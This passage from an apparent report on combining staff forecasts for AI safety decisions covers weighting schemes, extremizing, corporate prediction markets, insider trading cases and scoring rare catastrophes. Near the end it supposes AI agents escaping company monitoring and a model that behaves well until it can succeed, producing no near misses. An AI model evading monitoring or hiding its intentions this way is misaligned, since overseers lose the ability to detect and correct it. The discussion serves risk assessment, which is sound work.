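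In a small group, contribution weights can give weight to someone who helps only by offsetting another person's errors. On the ten events, removing Ana from the average of Ana, Ben and Cleo's predictions worsens its score by 0.060, removing Cleo worsens it by 0.036, and removing Ben improves it by 0.018. Ana would therefore get 62% of the weight, Cleo 38% and Ben none. Cleo did worse than the base rate on her own, but her very low numbers offset Ben's very high ones. Once Ben has no weight, Cleo has nothing to offset, and Ana would do better alone. In a crowd of hundreds, removing one person hardly changes anyone else's contribution, so this problem mostly disappears.

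Budescu and Chen also applied the method to professional economists' forecasts for the European Central Bank. On inflation, contribution weights improved the group's score by about 7%, while a simple average of the top six contributors improved it by 11%. Averaging fewer than three top contributors did worse than averaging everyone. A safety team that wants to use track records without estimating precise weights could take a simple average of its best five or six forecasters' predictions.

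### Pushing averages outward

Suppose three testers each think an update has a 15% chance of causing a serious incident, compared with a base rate of 5%. Any weighted average of their estimates is 15%. This is the right answer if all three are worried about the same test result. But if one found a fault in the model's code, another read alarming conversations with users, and the third discovered a gap in the monitoring, anyone who knew all three facts would be more worried than any of the testers.

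Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove a general version of this point. If forecasters are all well calibrated but sometimes disagree, any weighted average that uses more than one of them stays too close to the base rate. The usual remedy, called extremizing, is to push the average outward. It is easiest with log-odds, which for a probability *q* are ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)):

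new log-odds = base rate's log-odds + *a* × (average log-odds − base rate's log-odds)

If *a* is 1, the average doesn't change. For three calibrated people whose evidence is completely separate, *a* is 3. In the example, an *a* of 2 raises the 15% to 37%, and an *a* of 3 raises it to 66%.

It is easy to push the average forecast in the wrong direction. A common method, which Wang and colleagues used with *a* = 2, multiplies the average log-odds directly by *a*. This pushes the forecast away from 50% and would turn the testers' 15% into 3%, although all three were more worried than usual. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, it should move up, away from 20%, even though it is closer to 0% than to 100%. Most safety warnings are like this, because they raise a small probability to one that is still below 50%.

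*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that the limits of the probability scale can also distort averages. A person who ought to say 1% can mistakenly say 10%, but can't make an equally large error downward because the scale stops at 0%. Random errors therefore push an average of low probabilities up, toward 50%. These errors may make the average for a rare harm too high, but it may also be too low because people have separate evidence. Averaging log-odds or taking the median largely removes the first problem, and the company can then consider how far to adjust the result for the second.

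The less evidence forecasters share, the further their combined forecast should move from the base rate. Kahn gives the example of two slightly overconfident experts who give an event a 70% and an 80% chance when the base rate is 50%. The combined forecast should be 76% if their judgments overlap almost completely and 88% if they are independent.

Colleagues on a safety team share most of their evidence, so *a* should usually be close to 1. The company can raise it when the reasons in the log show that people reached similar numbers from separate evidence. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that *a* is another number somebody has to choose, and a few dozen settled forecasts are too few to estimate it precisely. If the team is overconfident as a group, the average should move toward the base rate instead.

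### Ana, Ben and Cleo on a new risk

A new risk comes up. Ana gives it a 10% chance, Ben 80% and Cleo 5%. Each of them has ten settled forecasts, and 30% of those earlier events happened. The company can combine the new forecasts in several ways:

| Rule | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 32% |
| Weight only for people who beat the base rate (Ana) | 10% |
| Halfway between those two | 21% |
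| Median | 10% |
| Contribution weights | 8% |

The simple average is hard to defend because it depends heavily on Ben. He gave all ten earlier events an 80% chance, so his 80% here doesn't suggest that this risk is worse than the others. Ten forecasts are also enough to show that he is far too alarmed. If events he rates at 80% really happened 80% of the time, three or fewer out of ten would happen less than 0.1% of the time. Cleo's record is nearly as bad in the other direction. If her 5% were accurate, three or more of the ten events would happen only about 1% of the time.

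Giving Ana all the weight goes too far. If she had assigned her three 60% forecasts at random, she would have had a 1 in 120 chance of picking exactly the right events. But if the company found her by searching the records of 100 employees, her success means little, because at least one of 100 people guessing at random would do the same more than half the time. She has also never forecast 10% before, so her record doesn't directly show how often her 10% forecasts come true.

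The company can use the shrinkage formula from the section on luck as a rough guide to how much to trust Ana. If luck and skill contribute equally to people's scores after 40 settled questions, the company would move 10/(10 + 40), or one fifth, of the way from the average to Ana's number after ten, which gives 27%. Going halfway would take 40 settled questions, and going nine-tenths of the way would take 360.

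But the company should correct Ben's and Cleo's forecasts for calibration before averaging them, which turns both into 30%. The average of 10%, 30% and 30% is 23%, and moving one fifth of the way from there to Ana's 10% gives 21%.

So the halfway answer is reasonable, although splitting the difference was a poor way to reach it. Ten settled forecasts can justify correcting people who are badly calibrated, but can justify only slightly more weight for the person who did best. The 21% is also rough. If the ten earlier events all came from the same release, they provide much less evidence than ten independent events would, and the company should trust the corrections less. It should also read Ben's reasons, since he usually says 80% and may have noticed something this time that the number doesn't show.

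### Weights by subject

Predicting test results requires knowledge of the model and the tests. A tester who does it well may still be bad at predicting how criminals will misuse the model, because that requires knowledge of people who are trying to hide what they do.

Little forecasting skill may carry over, even between closely related subjects. Among the economists Budescu and Chen studied who forecast both inflation and economic growth, 41% improved the group's forecasts on one but not the other. On the public website, forecasters' contributions in different fields were positively correlated, especially among military, policy and political questions, which suggests that some skill is general. When the researchers calculated separate weights for each field and tested them on new events, the weights helped in four of the five fields. On economic questions, they worsened the Brier score from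 0.163 to 0.214, though with only 16 events that may be chance.

Separate weights for each subject also split a small record into smaller ones. If each person has 40 settled forecasts, 30 might be about test results, eight about incidents and only two about misuse, too few to set a weight for that subject.

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, measured what subject weights add when data are plentiful. They combined the answers of seven AI models of varying quality to a hard multiple-choice test, using a fifth of the questions in each subject to set the weights. With equal weights, the combined answers were right on 83.8% of the remaining questions. A single weight for each model, based on its log score across all subjects, raised this to 87.0%, and separate weights by subject raised it to 87.8%. Most of the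 gain came from knowing which models were better overall. The best model alone got 88.0%, slightly more than any of these combinations. Identifying the best performer is much easier with AI models, which can answer thousands of seed questions, than with employees.

The classical model has a partial solution that needs no extra data. In one version, an expert gets more weight on questions where they give a narrower range. A tester who knows little about misuse can give wide ranges on questions about misuse and so have less influence on them. This works only for people who recognize the limits of their knowledge, so the company still needs to check their calibration.

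Most safety teams can sensibly start with one overall weight per person and adjust it for each subject as forecasts on that subject settle. The same shrinkage formula can determine how quickly the weight changes, with *n* counting only forecasts on that subject. With *c* at 40, a tester with ten settled misuse forecasts would have a misuse weight based one fifth on those forecasts and four fifths on the overall record. If nearly all of that overall record concerns test results, the company should also move the starting weight closer to everyone else's. Seed questions can help where a person has few settled forecasts on a subject. For example, the company could ask staff to estimate how many accounts it banned for fraud last quarter, or what share of reported misuse involved stolen passwords, before showing them the figures.

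## Running a prediction market among staff

A company can avoid choosing weights for its staff's predictions by letting them bet in a prediction market. They buy a contract when they think its price is too low and sell when they think it is too high, and the price at which they stop trading serves as the group's forecast.

### One trade in numbers

Suppose the invented company opens a market on whether it will withdraw update 42 within two weeks of release. Each contract pays 1 point if the company withdraws the update in that time and nothing otherwise. Every employee starts with 1,000 points of play money. The price is 0.10, which means a 10% chance, and Omar thinks the real chance is 30%.

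In a small company, Omar may find nobody willing to sell. Many firms therefore use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and raises its price as people buy. The economist Robin Hanson designed the usual version, in which a buyer's possible loss and gain are

loss if the event doesn't happen = *b* × ln((1 − old price)/(1 − new price))
gain if the event happens = *b* × ln(new price/old price)

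The company chooses *b*, and a larger *b* makes the price harder to move. With *b* at 1,000, Omar pays 251 points for 1,350 contracts, which raises the price to 0.30. He gains 1,099 points if the company withdraws the update and loses his 251 if it doesn't. If his 30% estimate is right, he gains 154 points on average. More contracts would cost him over 0.30 points each, so he stops there.

Omar's result is *b* times the difference between his log score and the log score of the old price, so the market maker pays people for improving on the previous forecast.

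Staff who win points have more to stake on the next question, so their forecasts count for more in the market price without anyone setting weights. Suppose only Omar and Ruth trade, with 1,000 points each, and Omar forecasts 50% while Ruth forecasts 5%. Suppose also that both follow the Kelly rule, which is to stake the share of a budget that makes it grow fastest in the long run. The price then equals the average of their forecasts weighted by their budgets, as Yagudin and colleagues explain. Because the two budgets are equal, the price here is 27.5%.

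| | Omar's points | Ruth's points | Omar's weight on the next question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| After a withdrawal | 1,818 | 182 | 91% |
| After no withdrawal | 690 | 1,310 | 34% |

A single withdrawal gives Omar ten times Ruth's influence. Colleagues are usually each right about some things, so a market that has settled only a handful of questions gives a lot of weight to luck. Such a large shift would be appropriate if one of them always knew the true probabilities and the only uncertainty was which one.

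### When profit is a fair track record

Trading profit, like Budescu and Chen's contribution weights, rewards people for knowing something their colleagues don't, because buying at the consensus price earns nothing on average.

Trading profit can be a misleading measure of forecasting skill. Someone who agrees with the price has no reason to trade, so a good forecaster may have no record. If the market maker opens at a clearly wrong price, the first person to log in makes an easy profit, a problem Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) discuss in *Corporate Prediction Markets*. Traders can also buy a contract at 0.02 and sell it at 0.04 without believing the event will happen. A prize for the richest trader encourages gambling, just as a prize for the best score does.

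Profit is a reasonable measure of a trader's track record when everyone starts with the same budget, trades in the same markets and has bet on many questions that have since been settled. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that, at all three companies they studied, traders who had done well tended to do well again.

### Google, Ford and Koch Industries

Cowgill and Zitzewitz's study is the largest test of markets inside companies. The third company it covered was Koch Industries, which makes fuels, chemicals and building materials. The published version calls it "Firm X".

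| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Main questions | Whether Google would meet its quarterly goals | Weekly car sales, appeal of new features | Economic data, commodity prices, politics |
| Who could trade | All staff | Marketing, engineering and design staff | 58 invited employees |
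| Active traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Raffle for a few $100 gift cards | Publicity for the best traders |
| Squared error compared with the firm's experts | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8% to 9% lower |

Google's staff prediction markets covered company goals such as numbers of users, quality ratings and launch dates. A third of the markets were on fun topics, meant to draw people in. Google reset everyone to the same budget each quarter, so past winners didn't keep their extra influence, although they were more likely to continue trading.

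The Ford comparison is the most demanding because Ford employs experts to forecast weekly sales, production depends on their forecasts, and hardly any traders could see them. But it covers only 78 forecasts over 13 weeks, and the market's greater accuracy could still be due to chance (p = 0.10). The statistical evidence that the markets did better is much stronger at Google and Koch, but the forecasts they had to beat were weaker. There the "expert forecast" came from an employee who had divided the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges, or picked a halfway value, when setting up the market. Traders could see those choices and improve on them.

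The study also doesn't compare the markets with a simple average of the same employees' forecasts, so although it shows that asking many people worked better than asking one expert, it doesn't show that betting was the best way to ask them.

Prices in Google's prediction market were too optimistic, mostly about whether projects would finish on time. The study's estimates imply that when the market gave a project an even chance of meeting its deadline, the real chance was about one in four. Markets on demand and product quality showed no clear optimism. The bias was therefore worst on outcomes that employees controlled. This is worrying for a safety market, because whether a team's safeguards hold is also an outcome the team controls.

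People working on a project, and their friends, made about 10% of the trades and tended to be optimistic. New hires were also optimistic. Longer-serving engineers at headquarters bet against the optimism and profited. A company that let only a model's own developers trade would exclude the people most likely to correct them.

Traders' moods also affected prices. After a 2% rise in Google's share price, contracts on good outcomes traded 3 to 4 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the effect disappeared within about two days. Google's traders also moved prices too far from the starting estimates, as if they overreacted to news. Ford's sales markets had a similar tendency, while Koch's prices showed almost no bias. Ford's markets on new features were badly overpriced, and features that got a mixed reception from employees apparently never won enough support in focus groups.

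The biases at Google and in Ford's sales markets had essentially disappeared by the end of the study. Experienced traders bet against the biases, and people who lost tended to drop out. Ford changed the format of its features markets after two weeks, so nobody knows whether they would have improved. At Google the improvement took two and a half years, so a company with a new safety market should distrust optimistic prices for some time.

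### Why firms closed markets that worked

At a company-wide meeting, a Google executive admitted that the company had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior leader for a new project. Staff trading in the prediction market had given the search low odds of success. "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company," the executive joked. Google changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted, and filled the post that quarter.

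Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or limited a market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a famous debacle. Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that executives may not want anyone to be able to measure a project's prospects until it is finished, or may already know about the trouble and want to keep it from the rest of the staff. A market price that implies an important project will fail may also be inside information, which would force a listed company to restrict its employees' share trading or tell investors. Google avoided markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. An AI company with listed shares would face the same difficulty with a market on serious incidents.

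Yagudin and colleagues describe Hanson's view that prediction markets are too politically disruptive because they expose hypocrisy and take away excuses. In his example, members of a hiring committee say they want the best candidate for the company, but they also want someone who will be good for their own faction. A market on which candidate would perform best would make it harder for them to favor their faction.

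Yagudin and colleagues, who were advising the lending company Upstart, recommended against company-wide internal markets. They were much more confident that companies abandon these markets than about why. They thought companies did so partly because useful questions are hard to write, the software was clumsy, and trading takes time and attention. They roughly estimated that Google spent $1.5 million in wages on its first market, with a range of $50,000 to $15 million. One of the three, Nuño Sempere, doubted Hanson's explanation because companies willingly buy statistical software that forecasts sales or staff turnover. He argued that companies that had tried markets would have kept them if they were as good as advertised.

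Neither explanation covers every case. The four closures fit Hanson's account well. But Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended along with a collaboration with outside academics, and Google's first market ended after its main advocates left, which looks more like neglect than censorship. Google later started a second market, so at least some people there thought the idea was worth trying again.

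Company insiders described their own markets in a special issue of The Journal of Prediction Markets, *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* (2009). Its editor, Koleman Strumpf, estimated that over a hundred companies had tried them. According to his summaries, Rite-Solutions co-founder Jim Lavoie credited the company's market with better morale and more innovation, and staff at General Electric's energy division used one to generate and rank ideas. Strumpf expected managers to resist these idea markets less than forecasting markets, because forecasts threaten people whose job is to decide what executives hear. He also warned that too many prices can overwhelm executives, and advised limiting markets to a few topics they care about. These accounts come mostly from people who ran the markets or sold the software, so they are better evidence of how to run a market than of how often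 markets help.

### Few traders, long waits and tiny prices

Having few traders is less of a problem than it seems. Koch's prices were better calibrated than Google's, even though Koch's markets had about nine trades each and Google's had more than 260. However, Koch's questions were mostly about subjects anyone could research, such as inflation and oil prices. On a safety question, the crucial fact may be in a test log that only three people have opened, and the company may not want a thousand others to see it. Google left some projects out of its market for that reason.

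Long waits do more damage, because a trader who bets on an event two years away can't use those points for anything else in the meantime. If the company resets budgets each quarter, the bet has to end before the answer is known. A company could end the wait early by paying out on the market's own final price, but traders would then try to guess what other traders will think. Cowgill and Zitzewitz call such markets beauty contests, and Ford ran them after its first features markets. The economist Marco Ottaviani pointed out a related weakness in General Electric's idea market in the special issue. The market closed before anyone had carried out the ideas, so no result could show which was best.

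Markets also give people little reason to correct the price of an unlikely event. Suppose a contract on a leak of users' conversations trades at 0.005, and an engineer works out that the real chance is 2%. With the same market maker as before, she can push the price to 0.02 for 15 points. She would gain 13 points on average, but lose 49 times in 50. If the price were 0.02 and the real chance 0.5%, correcting it would take 1,386 points, more than her whole budget, for an average gain of 8. By comparison, Omar's trade on the update earned an average of 154. Few people will spend an afternoon reading logs for 8 or 13 points, yet the difference between 2% and 0.5% might decide whether the company releases the model.

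The company could raise the stakes on such questions, but this would also raise the reward for anyone who can make the event happen.

### Manipulation and inside information

A manager who wants to launch update 42 might try to make it look safe by betting against a withdrawal. If the market puts the chance of a withdrawal at 0.30, betting a full budget of 1,000 points pushes that price down to 0.11. A colleague who still believes the chance is 30% can push the price back up with only 240 points, and expects to gain 132 points at the manager's expense.

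Research on price manipulation broadly supports this reasoning. Cowgill and Zitzewitz summarize a laboratory experiment by Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter in which manipulators did not make prices less accurate. Hanson and Oprea later argued that manipulators can even help, because they give others a reason to become informed. When people apparently tried to manipulate public markets, other traders bet against them. But an experiment by Lian Jian and Rahul Sami found that the effect of manipulation depended on how the participants' information was related. Correcting a manipulated price requires informed people who are free to trade against the manipulator. A team of twelve whose manager is known to want the launch may have no such people, particularly if the manager can see who is betting.

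A trader could also manipulate the event itself, which other traders cannot correct. Strumpf warned that employees might sabotage a project to profit from a market on it, and noted that causing a failure is far easier than causing a success. The problem is worse for rare events. At a price of 0.005, the honest engineer gains 13 points on average, while someone who knew that the leak would happen, perhaps because they intended to cause it, could stake 1,000 points and gain about 4,800.

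Hiding an event is even easier. An employee who has bet that there will be no serious incident this quarter has a reason to report one late or describe it as minor. The company can bar people who grade incidents from trading on them, cap the number of contracts anyone holds, and let an auditor see the names behind the trades. It should also use play money with small prizes, such as raffle tickets, so that people have little reason to leak private conversations. But barring everyone who could influence an event would exclude many of the people who understand it best.

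Prediction markets that pay real money can tempt staff to bet on confidential information. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, he looked up confidential company data and risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket, a public prediction market, in less than two months. Prosecutors say he made about $1.2 million. One of his alleged bets was that the singer D4vd would be Google's most-searched person of 2025, an outcome to which most traders gave "near-zero probability", according to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). A Google spokesperson quoted in ABC57's *Federal prosecutors charge Google engineer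 for allegedly using insider info* said the tool he used was available to all employees, but called such betting a serious breach of company policy.

In September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued that the bets were ordinary gambling, which commodities trading law does not cover, and that the United States has no authority over a foreigner betting on a foreign platform. They did not outright deny that he had profited from internal information, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

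OpenAI fired an employee for using the company's confidential information on outside prediction markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* reports that OpenAI bars only trades in which inside knowledge gives an unfair advantage, while the gun maker Smith & Wesson bars its staff from any prediction-market position connected with the company. Haque's *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?* (2026) reports that at least half of the largest US banks limited their employees' personal trades by November 2026. Apple had also announced restrictions by then, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026).

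These rules limit what outside markets could reveal about AI safety. Samuel Albanie, a researcher at Google DeepMind, would like to see outside markets on incidents at AI companies. No executive could close such a market because its forecast was unwelcome, and outsiders could bet on an incident without risking their careers. But the people who know most about a coming incident would break their employer's rules, and possibly the law, by trading on it. If they obey, the price will reflect only public information, and if they don't, the market will pay people who may be able to cause or conceal the incident. An outside market would be most useful for incidents that companies must disclose and for which outsiders have good evidence, such as how often similar companies have had them.

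### Markets compared with scored polls

A scored poll asks everyone for a probability, combines the answers and keeps each person's record. The Good Judgment Project ran both scored polls and prediction markets. Yagudin and colleagues quote Tetlock's book on the project, which reports that the markets beat teams of ordinary forecasters by about 20%, and that teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. These results show that a company can get excellent forecasts without a market. They don't show that polls are inherently better, because the markets may have had too little trading to reach their full accuracy, as Tetlock acknowledges, and the superforecasters had been selected for accuracy.

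For safety warnings, a poll has practical advantages over a market. It records a forecast from everyone on the panel, including people who agree with the majority and would never have traded. A tester who has lost most of their points can still register a strong warning. Forecasters can update every week or two, whereas traders have to watch the price because whoever reacts to news first takes the profit. A poll can also ask for reasons. But neither method rewards people for sharing them, since an employee who explains a discovery helps colleagues score just as well.

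An employee could also sabotage a poll by entering 99% and then causing the event. But the Brier score limits how much anyone can gain from one question, whereas a market's payoff for an unlikely event grows as the price falls.

Yagudin and colleagues describe a compromise in which employees enter probabilities and software bets for them in a simulated market. Employees would give a forecast, explain their reasons, and then forecast again, and the software would shift weight toward those who have been right. This removes the advantage of fast trading and the temptation to flip contracts. Staking the full Kelly amount would still shift the weights too fast for a small team, but the company can set the software to stake less. If it had staked a tenth of the Kelly amount for Omar and Ruth, one withdrawal would have raised Omar's weight from 50% to 54% instead of 91%.

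An open market is better suited to questions that many employees know something about and that settle within weeks, such as whether a team will finish its safety tests before the planned release date. Whoever decides on that release would want to know if staff gave the team only an even chance of finishing in time. The real chance could be lower still, since deadlines that staff at Google gave an even chance were met only about one time in four.

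## Catastrophes too rare to score

Suppose a company's models have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. Nadia, who has the odds exactly right, says 1%, and Tom says 0.1%. The formula for telling skill from luck gives 16 × 0.01 × 0.99/0.009², or roughly 2,000 independent trials, to separate them by Brier score. The log score would need about 1,070. The company gets one trial a year. Twenty companies that pooled their records would need about a century using the Brier score, and longer if they train their models in similar ways, because their trials would not be independent.

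Ten years without a catastrophe provide almost no evidence about who is right. The chance of ten quiet years is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, by Nadia's estimate and 99.0% by Tom's, so a quiet decade favors Tom by a factor of about 1.09. A manager who started with even odds should now give Tom a 52% chance of being right. It would take about 250 quiet years to bring the odds to ten to one in his favor, and a single catastrophe would then return them to about even.

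Tom will probably get the better score even though he understates the risk tenfold. Since Nadia is right, there is a 90% chance that nothing happens in the first ten years, and in that case Tom finishes ahead. A company that weighted warnings by these scores would shift influence from Nadia to Tom.

The company's choice of safeguards can depend on which of them it believes. If the catastrophe would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $100 million a year by Nadia's estimate and $10 million by Tom's. A safeguard that costs $30 million a year and removes the risk is worth buying by her estimate but not by his.

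### Judging forecasts only after disasters

If people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. Judging this way is tempting because quiet years provide so little evidence. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the public saw economists who had predicted it as having superior foresight. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter. The scientists were not acquitted until 2015.

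Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the dilemma with a simulation of 10,000 cases. The quantity to predict averages zero, and a third of its variance is predictable. An ideal forecaster knows the predictable part, an uninformed one always says zero, and an "extremist" takes the ideal forecast and adds 2.5. The table shows their mean squared errors:

| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes |
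|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The order reverses because an outcome in the top 5% is usually partly due to luck, which nobody can forecast. Those outcomes average about 2.1, while the ideal forecasts for them average only 0.7. Adding 2.5 to the forecasts raises their average to 3.2, which is too high but slightly closer to the outcomes. When outcomes are highly predictable, the ideal forecaster scores better on the extreme cases too, so the dilemma is worst for the events people understand least.

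The same thing happens to Ana, Ben and Cleo if the company scores only the three events that happened:

| Forecaster | Brier score, all ten events | Brier score, the three that happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.076 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Cleo | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Someone who always says 100% | 0.70 | 0 |

A colleague who predicted disaster every time would look perfect.

The reversal also occurs with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that was best across all quarters looked poor when they scored only the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth or highest inflation. In the high-inflation quarters, all four models even appeared to forecast better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes no sense as a measure of skill.

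Grouping forecasts by what people predicted, rather than by what happened, avoids the dilemma. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) illustrates this with supermarket sales. The forecast was too high for every item that sold nothing that day, since nobody predicts negative sales, but this doesn't show that the forecasts were biased. A fair test is whether all the items forecast to sell ten sold ten on average. After an incident, a company should likewise look up everything its staff rated at 80%, including the events that never happened.

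People can still game this check if they know the cutoff. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) gives the example of a weather agency that compares two systems only when system A forecasts at least 20 mm of rain. A's developers can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm. Similarly, if a company reviews only warnings of 20% or more, a nervous employee can avoid review by writing 19%.

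### Scoring rules weighted toward extremes

A company might instead score every forecast but count disasters more heavily. The obvious way to do this gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the company multiplies the Brier penalty by ten whenever the event happens. Someone who believes the probability is *p* and writes down *q* then expects a penalty of

10*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

which is smallest when *q* = 10*p*/(1 + 9*p*). A person who believes 1% should therefore write 9%.

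The remedy is to attach the weights to the questions before anyone knows the outcome. The company could ask for the probability that the year's worst incident will affect more than 100 users, more than 1,000, more than 10,000 and so on. It scores every answer whatever happens, and gives the larger sizes more weight:

weighted score = Σ *w*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²

Here *w*ₖ is the weight for size *k*, *q*ₖ is the stated probability of exceeding that size, and *o*ₖ is 1 if the incident exceeded it and 0 if not. Each term is an ordinary Brier score times a fixed number, so forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

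Lerch and colleagues tested a continuous version of this score in their simulation, putting all the weight on outcomes above the top-5% cutoff. The ideal forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575 (lower is better), so the ideal forecaster again ranked ahead of the extremist. But the uninformed forecaster scored 0.019, almost the same as the ideal one. Weighting removes the reward for exaggerating risk, but does much less to identify who knows more about extremes.

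Weighting also can't make up for missing observations. In another simulation, with 100 observations per test, Lerch and colleagues raised the cutoff until no outcome exceeded it. The forecaster who gave the extreme region less probability then got the better score, even when extremes were actually fairly common. Tom benefits from the same effect in a quiet decade. Overall, the weighted scores did not consistently detect the better forecaster more often than unweighted ones.

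Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that part of the problem would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose no incident can cause more than $1 billion of damage, and Nadia's forecast reflects this exactly. Tom copies her forecast but moves a small share of his probability, λ, to much larger disasters. For any proper scoring rule, including the weighted ones, the gap between their expected scores is at most

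λ/(1 − λ) × a constant

The constant depends on the rule and the two forecasts Tom is mixing, but not on λ. He can make the gap as small as he likes by shrinking λ, even though he and Nadia still disagree completely about the worst that can happen. So no proper scoring rule can guarantee a noticeable penalty for being wrong about the worst case.

Brehmer and Strokorb point out that less extreme quantities, such as high quantiles, are easier to score. A company could sensibly ask staff to estimate the loss it will exceed in only one year out of 20, but checking their answers would still take decades.

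### AI weather models and the choice of test

Even with plenty of extreme events, the ranking of forecasters can depend on the test. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how three AI weather models and HRES, a physics-based model that the European weather center uses, forecast the same record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022.

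When the researchers scored only the cases in which a record was broken, HRES generally did best. They then used Taggart's threshold-weighted squared error for single-number forecasts, which also counts false alarms. On this measure, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer forecast ranges, and the AI model Aurora was generally best.

HRES predicted about 1.5 heat records for each one that occurred. It missed 47% of the actual records, and 65% of the records it predicted did not happen. Aurora predicted only 0.4 for each actual record and missed 73%, but 29% of its predicted records did not happen. A test limited to actual records leaves out false alarms, which are HRES's main fault. The threshold-weighted error has the opposite bias. It penalizes a forecast one degree above the record when the temperature ends one degree below it three times as heavily as the reverse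 mistake.

Biegert and colleagues separated calibration from discrimination and found that the four models were about equally good at telling record-breaking conditions from others. Their scores differed mostly because some models predicted records more often than others. Four models and one year of weather are a narrow basis for general conclusions, but a score that treats false alarms as three times worse than misses would be a strange choice for catastrophes. Before it sees anyone's forecasts, the company should decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss, and choose the score accordingly.

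### Scoring precursor events

Since catastrophes are too rare to score, a company can instead score forecasts of precursor events, which are smaller, more frequent events that people expect to come before a catastrophe. Suppose one kind of near miss has a 20% chance of happening each month. If Nadia says 20% and Tom says 2%, they disagree by the same factor of ten as before, but about 80 questions are now enough to show which of them is more accurate. If the company asks about ten unrelated kinds of near miss each month, it will have 80 questions in eight months.

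Nuclear regulation provides a precedent, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a program to find and rank precursors since 1979. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes how NRC staff screen the incident reports that power plants must file. For an event such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the probability that it would have led to reactor core damage. For faulty equipment, they calculate how much the fault raised that probability while it lasted. A fault counts as a precursor if it raised the probability by at least one in a million. Either kind of event counts as a "significant" precursor if the calculated figure is at least one in 1,000.

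Many precursors look minor. In 2024 a failed gasket caused an oil leak in an emergency diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York. The NRC rated it "white", meaning it raised the chance of core damage by between one in a million and one in 100,000. The program ranks events that have already happened, so it is a precedent for defining and grading precursors. It doesn't test whether people who forecast precursors well can also forecast a meltdown.

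That depends first on the link between the precursor and the catastrophe. Suppose AI agents (models that act on their own) escape a company's monitoring ten times a year, and one escape in 1,000 leads to catastrophe. The yearly risk is then about 1%. Staff can build a record by predicting how often agents escape, but their scores would be the same if only one escape in 10,000 led to catastrophe and the yearly risk were 0.1%. Nadia and Tom could therefore agree on every precursor and still disagree tenfold about the risk of catastrophe.

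NRC estimates this link with computer models of individual plants, which calculate what combinations of failures would damage the core. One aim of the program is to give NRC feedback for improving those models. Engineers can also test a pump or a generator separately. An AI company can do the same with its monitors and access controls, but it has no comparably well-established model of how an escape would turn into a catastrophe.

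The precursor also has to be something that would happen on the way to the catastrophe. A count of clumsy escape attempts is poor evidence about a model that behaves well until it has a good chance of succeeding, because such a model might produce no near misses. The company also has to count precursors consistently. If it makes incidents easier to report, the count may rise while the danger falls, and a forecaster who anticipated the reporting change will seem good at predicting risk.

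Even if all this holds, skill at forecasting precursors may not carry over to the catastrophe, just as skill at predicting test results may not carry over to misuse. Researchers have begun to study this with a tournament on existential risks. A company can partly test it by checking whether people who forecast minor incidents well also forecast serious ones well, since it will see at least some of both. If they don't, there is little reason to expect them to forecast catastrophes well.

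### Forecasting rare model behaviors from test queries

A company can estimate how often some precursors occur from tests, rather than relying on judgment. But it may test a model on 1,000 queries and then release it to answer billions, so behavior that never appeared in testing can appear every day after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to extrapolate from a small number of test queries to the much larger number a model answers after release.

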